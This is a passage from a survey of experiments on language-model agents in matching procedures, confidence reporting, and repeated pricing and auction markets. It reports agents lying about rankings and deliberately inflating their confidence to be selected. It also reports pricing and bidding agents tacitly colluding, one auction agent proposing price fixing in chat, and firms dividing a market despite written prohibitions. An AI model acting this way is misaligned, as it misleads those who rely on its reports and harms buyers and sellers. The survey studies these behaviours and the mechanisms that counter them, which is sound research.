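1. Ana and Ben apply to X, which accepts Ana. Carl applies to Y, which accepts him.
2. Ben applies to Y. He has the highest priority there, but the seat has gone.
3. Ben gets Z, his last choice.

If Ben falsely ranks Y first, he competes with Carl for it in the first round and wins, so he gets his second choice instead of his last.

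Under deferred acceptance, every acceptance is provisional until the end. If everyone ranks truthfully, X holds Ana's application and Y holds Carl's in the first round. Ben then applies to Y and gets it without lying, because his higher priority there displaces Carl, who moves on to Z.

| | Ben ranks truthfully | Ben ranks Y first |
|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism | Z | Y |
| Deferred acceptance | Y | Y |

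Under deferred acceptance, falsely ranking Y first gains Ben nothing, because being rejected by X doesn't weaken his claim on Y. It could also make him miss X if Ana unexpectedly ranked another school first. Deferred acceptance is therefore strategy-proof for the students, unlike the Boston mechanism.

Zhu and colleagues tested deferred acceptance with the same four older models, using four students and four schools. The prompt listed each student's true ranking, so an agent only had to copy it. It also named the schools that most applicants favoured, which doesn't affect the best ranking to submit. On average, the agents put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order.

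A short statement that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" reduced the error rate to 0.2%. Asking agents which school they would propose to after a rejection raised it to 7.8%, and asking what other students believed about them raised it to 9.1%. The drop suggests that misunderstanding caused most of the errors. The researchers think the other prompts gave the models more reasons to second-guess their true ranking without showing them that it was safe to report.

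They also tested an obviously strategy-proof version that asks one student at a time whether a given school is its favourite among those left. GPT-4o and Gemini made no mistakes, Gemma made 3 in 210 decisions, and Claude made 16 in 194. We can't tell from these figures whether the questions worked better than full rankings, because a wrong decision here isn't comparable to a wrongly ordered pair of schools in a ranking.

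### Five matching procedures compared

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested GPT-5.2 without reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents applied for five places, and all of them knew everyone's preferences and priorities, which makes it easiest to find a profitable lie. The researchers used five sets of preferences and three stories, about jobs, high schools and nurseries, and ran each combination 100 times. Besides the Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance, they tested three other procedures:

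- **Random serial dictatorship.** Applicants choose one at a time in random order from the places that are left. It is strategy-proof.
- **Top trading cycles.** A program draws an arrow from each applicant to its favourite place, and from each place to the applicant with the highest priority there. When the arrows form a loop, each applicant in it gets the place it points to, and the process repeats with those who remain. In effect, the applicants trade priorities. It is also strategy-proof.
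- **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance.** An applicant sometimes holds a place for a while, displaces someone and then loses the place anyway. This version finds such applications, removes them and runs deferred acceptance again. Applicants can do better as a result, but a false ranking sometimes pays.

The table shows how often agents and people submitted their true ranking. The human figures come from earlier experiments, and only the experiments on the two kinds of deferred acceptance used instructions and preferences that closely matched those given to the agents.

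| Procedure | Strategy-proof? | Truthful language-model agents | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini, generally higher for GPT-5.2 than under the efficiency-adjusted version | 56–96% |
| Boston mechanism | No | Far lower than under the others | Widespread misreporting |

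(The figures for agents in the two deferred acceptance rows are averages over the two sets of preferences in which a false ranking can pay under the efficiency-adjusted version.)

Under the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported mostly got a place at least as good as the one they would have got if everyone had been truthful. The agents also misreported much more often under this mechanism, where lying could help them, than under deferred acceptance, where rankings were usually truthful. Together, these results suggest that the agents lied deliberately to get better places. However, several agents often misreported in the same run, so comparing their places with the fully truthful outcome doesn't isolate what each gained from its own false ranking.

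Under the efficiency-adjusted version, agents that submitted false rankings often got worse places, even when the preferences made a profitable lie possible. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether these agents had misunderstood the rules or had tried to be too clever. The prospect of gain may explain why they lied, but they misjudged which lie would work.

Gemini could not have gained from its false rankings under top trading cycles. The procedure is harder to follow than choosing in turn, so Gemini most likely misunderstood it. Truthful rankings would always have produced a matching in which no applicant could get a better place without another getting a worse one, but in some of the job-market settings, fewer than half of the runs produced such a matching.

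GPT-5.2 also misreported more often when the agents were described as job seekers than when they were described as students or parents, although the rules and preferences were the same. Perhaps the job-market story prompts the model to act tactically, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

In their written reasoning, the models sometimes named the procedures and mentioned dominant strategies, although the prompts did neither. Some of their truthfulness may therefore come from remembering that honesty is the best strategy in a well-known procedure, and it might not extend to an unfamiliar one.

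### Overstated confidence

Agents can also misreport how sure they are. Some systems ask several agents for an answer and a confidence level, and use only the answers with the highest confidence. An agent that benefits from having its answer used has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how payoffs change the confidence that agents report. Each group had six agents, two on each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoffs. When being selected brought a benefit, agents reported confidence 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they repeated the report with nothing at stake. Among eligible agents, 95.8% crossed the cutoff for selection.

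This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that agents deliberately overstated their confidence for gain. General overconfidence would also have appeared in the neutral report, and the agents had no new evidence that could have made them more certain.

An obvious remedy is to score agents on their accuracy. The Brier score, in the form Zhou and colleagues use, is 1 − (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reported confidence and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an agent believes that its answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 0.6, its average score is

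1 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.76.

If it reports 0.7, its average score is

1 − (0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7²) = 0.75.

An honest report gets the best score, so an agent that cares only about its score has reason to report truthfully. But an agent that exaggerates by 0.1 loses only 0.1² = 0.01 points. If the exaggeration lifts its report past a cutoff of 0.65, and selection is worth more than 0.01 points to it, the agent does better by exaggerating. Giving the score ten times the weight would raise the loss to 0.1 points, but an agent only 0.01 below the cutoff could still reach it and lose just 0.001. Whatever weight the score has, agents close enough to the cutoff gain by exaggerating.

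In the experiment, adding this score reduced the average exaggeration from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

### Charging agents for the places they take

Zhou and colleagues therefore propose a rule that they call the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism. It changes an agent's payoff in four ways:

1. It subtracts whatever the agent gains from being selected.
2. It pays a selected agent if its answer turns out to be right.
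3. It charges the agent for what its selection costs the others, measured by their reported confidence.
4. It adds the Brier score, so that an agent far from the cutoff also has a reason to report its exact belief.

Suppose there is one place, a correct selected answer earns 1 point, and the only other agent reports 0.7. An agent that wins the place pays 0.7, because it displaces the other agent. Leaving out the Brier score, its average payoff is:

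| Agent's true belief | Reports 0.6 and is not selected | Reports 0.8 and is selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 |

An agent with a belief of 0.6 now loses by exaggerating, and one with a belief of 0.8 gains by reporting honestly. As in a second-price auction, an agent's report determines whether it wins, but someone else's report sets the price.

Checking every answer would be expensive, so the mechanism checks a random sample and scales up the payments that depend on an answer being right. If it checks one answer in ten, it multiplies those payments by ten. The average payment stays the same, but individual payments vary much more.

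In another test, agents could see the expected payoff from each possible report before they chose one. The table compares the full rule with a simpler one that subtracts the benefit of selection and adds the Brier score, but has no charge for displacing others:

| Rule | Average distance from initial belief | Crossed the cutoff | Selected the same agents as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | Not given here |
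| Benefit subtracted, plus Brier score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Full mechanism | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both rules that subtract the benefit nearly eliminated exaggeration. The simpler rule, which doesn't charge agents for displacing others, more often produced the selection that honest reports would have. The charge's main advantage is that it increases the penalty for false reports that change who gets selected, which helps if agents calculate their payoffs only approximately.

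With only the Brier score, more agents crossed the cutoff when they could see the payoffs than in the earlier test without a calculator. The comparison is rough because the tests were separate, but the increase is consistent with agents exaggerating for gain. Better information about payoffs helps an agent to be honest only if honest reporting gives it a higher payoff.

The mechanism works only for answers that someone can check, and its guarantee assumes that agents care about their average payoff in the current round. The platform must also know exactly what selection is worth to each agent. If being selected brings an agent future customers and the platform doesn't subtract that benefit, agents near the cutoff can again gain by exaggerating.

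## Bidders and sellers that cooperate against the other side of the market

Cooperation between agents can harm people outside the game. Sellers who all keep their prices high cooperate at their customers' expense, and bidders who all keep their bids low cooperate at the seller's expense. Several teams have tested whether language-model agents do this when told only to earn as much as possible.

### Why undercutting resembles defection

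Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market in which four sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. The sellers' profits per period depend on their prices:

| Prices | Profit of one seller | Profit of each other seller |
|---|---|---|
| All charge 2.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One charges 1.50, the others 2.05 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| All charge 1.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The lowest price, 1.33, is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and economists call it the competitive price. The monopoly price, 2.05, gives the sellers the highest joint profit. A seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 earns 0.34 instead of 0.20 in that period, but only 0.08 per period afterwards if its rivals respond by charging the competitive price for good. By the formula for grim trigger, keeping the monopoly price is at least as profitable as this cut if the chance of another period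 is at least (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54.

Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price earns the four sellers 0.48 more in total and costs their customers 0.66.

Bidders face a similar dilemma. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both value an item at *v*. If they compete, they bid close to *v* and earn almost nothing. If both bid almost nothing, each wins half the time and earns *v*/2 on average, but a bidder that adds one cent wins every time. With *n* bidders, each earns only *v*/*n* by cooperating, so the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, which rises from 1/2 for two bidders to 0.9 for ten. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* reports a matching pattern in repeated auctions between language models, which coordinated without communicating when there were few bidders and competed when there were many.

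Bidders can gain by cooperating to keep bids low even in a second-price auction, where no single bidder can gain by misreporting the item's value to them. If the item is worth $30 to one bidder and $27 to the other, the second can bid $5, so the winner pays $5 instead of $27. The winner can do the same for the other bidder in a later auction.

### Two sellers and two prompts

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent received its own cost and, after each period, both prices and its own sales and profit. It was not told how demand depended on prices or that its rival was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Each also wrote plans, which were included in its own next prompt.

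The researchers compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. In one, they warned agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The profitability prompt led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the maximum. When asked, agents with that prompt said that undercutting increases sales, so the difference wasn't because they didn't know this.

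The table shows average results over the last 50 periods for the other versions, with a cost of 1 per unit:

| | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| *Competitive benchmark* | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profitability prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| *Monopoly benchmark* | 1.92 | 33.8 |

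In a February 2026 test with high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 still charged well above the competitive price. An agent that puts less weight on future profit has less reason to keep its price high, but telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit hardly changed its prices.

When two agents with different prompts competed, both charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the undercutting prompt earned more. An owner who wants profit may therefore prefer the undercutting prompt, even though it makes high prices harder to sustain.

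Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked for a new price. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average, whereas sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers erased the agent's other notes in both tests, so the opposite results must come from what the sentences said. This is stronger evidence that written reasoning affects behavior than the rationales from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although the effects are small next to the monopoly markup of 0.92.

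### Bidders that keep their bids low

In the auction part of the same study, two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item worth *v* to both. One prompt reminded them that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often. Average profit was 0.115*v* with the first prompt and 0.006*v* with the second. If both agents bid nothing, they would earn 0.5*v* each, so even with the first prompt they earned less than a quarter of the possible profit.

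*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, April 2026) reported much fuller cooperation between Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. The bidders share a resource in proportion to their bids, and each pays what it bid. If two bidders each value the whole resource at 2, the equilibrium bid is 0.5, and each gets half the resource, worth 1, for a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9, and the operator's revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. A bidder still has a reason to defect, because bidding 0.35 against 0.1 would earn it about 1.2.

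The agents settled near the best joint outcome for the bidders in all three plotted trials. However, the prompt had given them most of the strategy. It explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, and advised agents to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Agents told to consider only the current round went to the equilibrium. Those told only to maximise their total over all rounds changed their bids slowly, and their results depended on their first moves. The experiment shows that the model can carry out a low-bidding scheme, but it is weak evidence that the model would start one.

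In a second game, where agents chose quantities, an agent retaliated when the researchers made its partner take too much, and cooperated again once the partner cut back. The agent also took more in the last two of ten rounds. In larger groups, agents failed to cooperate when they could see only the group's total, although that was all they needed to calculate their own payoffs.

### Markets with different models

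Real sellers may use agents from different companies. In October 2026, Lee tested this case with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash, all with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 periods, and Lee repeated each combination 20 times. In the table, a profit index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. The buyers' index is 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the competitive price.

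| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Buyers' index | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 16 |
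| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.91 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 5 |

Mixing models did not reliably protect buyers. The profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, but the difference was not significant. Markets with one of each model were close to competitive, but sellers did better in markets that combined Gemini and Claude than in markets with only Gemini or only Claude. None of the differences between individual mixed markets and their single-model counterparts remained significant in the main test after correction for multiple comparisons, so most of them are uncertain.

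Gemini opened at the highest price and then earned less than the models that priced slightly below it. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and had a profit index of 0.59, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and had a profit index of 0.87. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut Gemini, it cut its own price in the next period only 22% of the time.

### What the agents can see

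Access to rivals' prices can affect agents' prices as much as the choice of model does. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices charged roughly the monopoly price. The paper measures how far prices exceed the competitive level with an index that equals 1 at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved this index, and so did replacing the history with a summary. The index was 0.13 when both changes were made and agents also chose probabilities over prices, updating them only every 50 periods. Each setting had five runs, and results varied widely between runs in some settings.

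Agents can coordinate more easily when they see each other's prices, just as they can when they see each other's source code, but hiding prices doesn't reliably prevent coordination. In single runs that paired two different Gemini 3 Flash set-ups, the market price near the end averaged 0.36 when both agents saw all prices and 0.26 when one couldn't see its rival's price. The lower price was about twice the competitive level.

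A rival that learns quickly can also bring high prices down. One conventional learning algorithm kept its price just below a language-model agent's high price and took 71% of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the agent stopped charging its high price, and both sellers' prices fell.

### Warnings, damages and published sanctions

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three remedies. With the profitability prompt, the sellers' prices, on a scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly, were:

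| Remedy | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt that someone monitors the market | 0.24 |
| Expected damages subtracted from profits | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices | −0.37 |

The damages grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. Agents saw their reduced profits but not the formula, so the remedy didn't require them to understand the law. The third seller had the largest effect, but it also added ordinary competition and pushed prices below the new competitive level. Each setting had only seven runs, and the original problem was milder than with GPT-4. With the undercutting prompt, prices were slightly below the competitive level even without a remedy.

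Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested published rules with escalating sanctions. They used the market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which two firms choose how much of two products to make. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents had divided that market between them, with each firm specialising in one product. The newer study paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with copies of themselves and with each other, for 90 runs per condition:

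| Condition | Runs with severe market division |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Published rules with sanctions | 5.6% |

Under the last condition, a program checked firms' production for signs of market division. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it. Firms could return to good standing by changing their behaviour. The threat of penalties alone was not enough to deter the firms, as the program took some action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

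Breaking the written prohibition cost a firm nothing, and GPT-5 Mini divided the market more strongly with it than without any rules.

The sanctions may have helped buyers less than the fall from 50% to 5.6% suggests. The program punished firms for specialisation and concentration, and the researchers judged the result by the same two measures. A firm could learn to look competitive on both while still producing too little. The weakness of Garra's damages is that the regulator has to know the competitive price.

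### Understanding, habit or failure?

Sellers that can talk sometimes collude openly. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, one agent used an optional chat to propose "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". High prices are harder to interpret when sellers don't communicate, and researchers disagree about three explanations.

**The agents may expect retaliation.** The effect of sentences about price wars supports this, as does the fall in prices when agents can't see their rivals. But retaliation was often weak. In the GPT-4 runs with the profitability prompt, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's own price was predicted to be only about 1 cent lower in the next period. Gemini and Claude also didn't respond to most late undercuts in Lee's markets.

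**The agents may share a habit from training.** Every Gemini seller in Lee's experiment opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. *Collusive Pricing Under LLM* (Cao and Hu, 2026) shows in theory how, when both sellers use the same model, its tendency to recommend high prices can raise both sellers' prices. A habit that only one model has can't explain why Gemini and Claude reached the highest profits together, although different models may have learned similar habits.

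**The agents may fail to find a better price.** Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at a price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, so their talk of cooperation doesn't show that they understood the market. The consultancy Keystone found no lasting collusion in longer, small-scale runs with GPT-4o and o3-mini. Its o3-mini agents needed 500 to 700 periods to reach the competitive price, so a 300-period experiment would have ended before they reached it. Slow learning is less likely to explain the Claude markets, which usually settled within 15 periods.

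These explanations predict different results in experiments that change one thing at a time:

| Test | Expecting retaliation | Habit | Failure to find a better price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price briefly | Rivals cut theirs, then return to the high price | Rivals mostly keep their prices | No consistent response |
| Use a rival whose high price never changes | The agent learns to undercut it | The agent keeps its price high | The agent undercuts only if it happens to try a lower price |
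| Announce the last period | Prices fall, at least near the end | Prices stay the same | Prices stay the same |
| Show the profit from every possible price | Prices can stay high | Prices stay high | Prices fall |

Existing results cover only parts of this table. GPT-4 did not respond to the instruction about earlier profit, which is evidence against careful calculation about the future, but the instruction was vague and the game had no announced end. Bichler and colleagues propose a more general test, which measures whether one seller can earn more by switching to any other pricing strategy while its rivals keep responding as before. If it can earn much more, the high prices are not an equilibrium, whatever the agents write about cooperation. They have not yet established whether their own high-price markets would pass this test.

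## How far the results carry over to other settings

Most of the experiments so far describe a game in one way, with one set of payoffs, to a handful of models. The resulting cooperation rate may depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with cooperation. If so, it doesn't measure cooperation, which researchers call a problem of construct validity. The rate may also describe play in that game correctly but predict poorly what the same agent does in other settings, which is a problem of external validity.

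### Payoff size, language and layout

In theory, multiplying every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same positive number should not affect play. The order of the payoffs stays the same, and the multiplier cancels out of the continuation threshold, (T−R)/(T−P). Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether agents do behave the same way when payoffs are scaled.

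Five models each played ten rounds against a copy of themselves and were told the number of rounds. The prompt described an interrogation and asked agents to keep their total penalty low. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompt in five languages. They also told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The agents played 10,000 games in total.

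The first two columns below give each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two show how many percentage points higher the cooperation rate was when agents were told they were cooperative rather than selfish.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, no penalty above 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
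| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Chance alone would rarely produce ranges this wide. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary in size. The largest changes came at the smallest payoffs, which may be why Kundu and colleagues saw hardly any effect when they multiplied payoffs by 3 or 10. The models also changed in different directions, so the average over all five varied by only 15.4 points.

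When the penalties were small, all five models cooperated less if the prompt called them cooperative, and Qwen and Grok did so at larger penalties too. The game was presented as a story about an interrogation, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police. The researchers didn't test this reading, and it wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini showed this effect only at small penalties. Another possibility is that models process numbers below 1 differently, since such payoffs are rare in text.

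The effect of payoff size also depended on the language of the prompt, and was largest in English for four of the five models. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties and then asked agents to maximise a reward, so the differences may come partly from this inconsistency.

The layout of a prompt can affect results. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve small open-weight models through five games, changing one detail of the prompt at a time. Changes that only presented the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the content, such as a new persona or an instruction to reason step by step, had one in 56 of 111. One of the presentation changes, listing the two actions in the opposite order, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. Nobody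 could have known beforehand which changes would matter, so a result from a single version of a prompt needs checking against other versions.

### Adding a moral story

A change of units gives an agent no reason to act differently, but a change of story can. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, embedded the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a two-player public goods game in three business situations:

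- **Contractual reporting.** Two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them.
- **Privacy protection.** Two competing AI companies can respect their users' privacy or violate it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, a company that violates it alone wins 75% of new users, but the market shrinks if both do.
- **Green production.** Two competitors can make a household cleaner in a safe way or in a cheaper, harmful one.

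The agents had no stated goal. Each played with one partner that always cooperated and one that always defected. In some games, an agent that earned too little in any round was eliminated. The table shows average cooperation, counting partial contributions to the public good in proportion:

| Model | Neutral description | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
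| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more when the story made defection morally wrong. Backmann and colleagues emphasise that no model behaved morally throughout, but their standard was high. Half of the partners always defected, so a tit-for-tat player would score only about 50%.

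The models rank in almost the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.91. The neutral game therefore predicted well which models would cooperate most in the moral versions, but it was a poor guide to how often they would cooperate. GPT-4o and o3-mini had the same cooperation rate in the neutral game, but GPT-4o's rate was 21 percentage points higher in the moral versions.

Most models cooperated most in the contract story and least in the one where privacy was at stake. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players may explain this, because the agents were partners in the contract story and competitors in the other two. All the models cooperated less when they risked elimination. Rewording the prompts had little effect by comparison. Three paraphrases of two prompts changed the cooperation of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of 1.8 points.

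These games are still payoff tables with a story attached. An agent picked one of two listed options or chose how much to contribute, and never had to recognize unprompted that a business decision raised a moral question.

### Games that models already know

A model may also repeat what it has read about a famous experiment. The code-reading test obfuscated names to remove clues to the game, but a model can still recognise a game from its payoffs. Bin Tareaf instead changed the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour was no longer the best choice.

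One test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally, both get nothing after a rejection, and people often reject offers below about a third. In the changed version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points:

| Offer | Typical human response in the normal game | Best response when rejecting pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
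| 20 | Reject | Reject |
| 37 | Accept | Reject |
| 45 | Accept | Accept |

Only offers between about 30 and 40 show whether a model is recalling human behaviour or calculating from the new payoffs. Of the twelve models, only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 switched from rejecting to accepting at 40, and it was the only one with reasoning training. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which matches the human threshold rather than the new payoffs. Memory doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40.

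Another version made cooperation the better choice in every round of a repeated game. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in the last round 32% of the time. Defecting at the end is a well-known pattern in the normal game, but here it only lowered the agent's score.

More recent models may rely less on remembered strategies. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, found the best strategy in Crayton's tests even when no well-known strategy was optimal.

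Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the games, whether they could name the experiment from its instructions. Their answers did not predict how they played. But a model can recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma without concluding that someone is testing it, so this result doesn't show whether agents behave differently when they suspect a test. To find out, researchers would have to give the same agents the same decision twice, once in an obvious experiment and once in what looks like ordinary work.

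### Comparisons with people

Some researchers use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. Bin Tareaf mainly wanted to check whether that works. The next table compares six of the models with typical human results. The public goods columns show what share of their points players contributed.

| | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods, round 1 | Public goods, round 10 |
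|---|---|---|---|
| *People* | 20–50% | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 57% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 97% |

None of the twelve models cooperated at a rate within the human range. In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data started close to the human level, but none ended there. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three and fell only in Qwen3-32B, which had started far below the human level.

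Simple rules can produce the human pattern. When players followed a rule of contributing more when others do, contributions fell from 48% to 7% in the same game. A basic learning rule cooperated in 42% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The option to punish free-riders usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent most on punishment. A researcher who used these agents to predict whether fines would help a human group could therefore predict the opposite of the real effect.

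An October 2026 study, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people over 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 always cooperated in both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. These differences are uncertain because each model played only one game per condition. The human rate of 56.1% lies outside Bin Tareaf's range, so what counts as human-like depends on the details of the experiment.

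Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more human-like. In one game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two thirds of the average choice. Perfect reasoners who expect the same of each other would all choose 0. People choose about 37 on average, while frontier models chose about 18 in research cited in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026).

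This mismatch is a serious problem for simulating people, but not for studying how agents behave. If agents buy and sell on people's behalf, the agents' behaviour determines the outcome, even if it is unlike human behaviour. A study of agents therefore has to match the model, instructions and tools of the agents in use. A small open-weight model from 2024 may represent a current shopping agent as poorly as it represents a person.

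### Do agents adapt to their opponents?

We can apply results from one set of opponents to another only if we know how an agent responds to its opponent. Several findings suggest that agents respond too little. Han and colleagues compared how much an agent's move depended on its own previous move and on its opponent's. A tit-for-tat player's move would depend only on its opponent's previous move. All five models' moves depended more on their own previous moves, although the difference was small for Claude. Qwen even cooperated slightly less after its opponent had cooperated.

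Part of this pattern may come from the experiment's design. Half the agents were told they were cooperative and half were told they were selfish, and an agent that sticks to its assigned role will repeat its own moves.

Teo found something similar in models that had no assigned roles. Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes played a ten-round public goods game, and their contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models contributed more when the prompt described an indefinite game than when it gave a fixed number of rounds, but they did not contribute less when told it was the last round. Teo concludes that the models recognise a type of game and choose a level of cooperation to suit it, without working through the rounds.

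Other agents have adapted much more. In the collective-risk games of Huynh and colleagues, the type of partner explained most of the variation in contributions for four of five models. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs with exploitable patterns. The strongest models won more often than people had against the same programs, and could exploit more complex patterns.

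Winning at rock-paper-scissors requires detecting a pattern and using it, and an agent can detect the pattern but fail to use it. Suppose that in another game you get 4 points if you and your opponent both choose A, 2 if you both choose B and nothing otherwise. If you believe your opponent chooses A 60% of the time, A earns you an average of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points and B earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so it is best to choose A every time. If you choose A only two thirds of the time, you average about 1.9 points even though your belief is correct.

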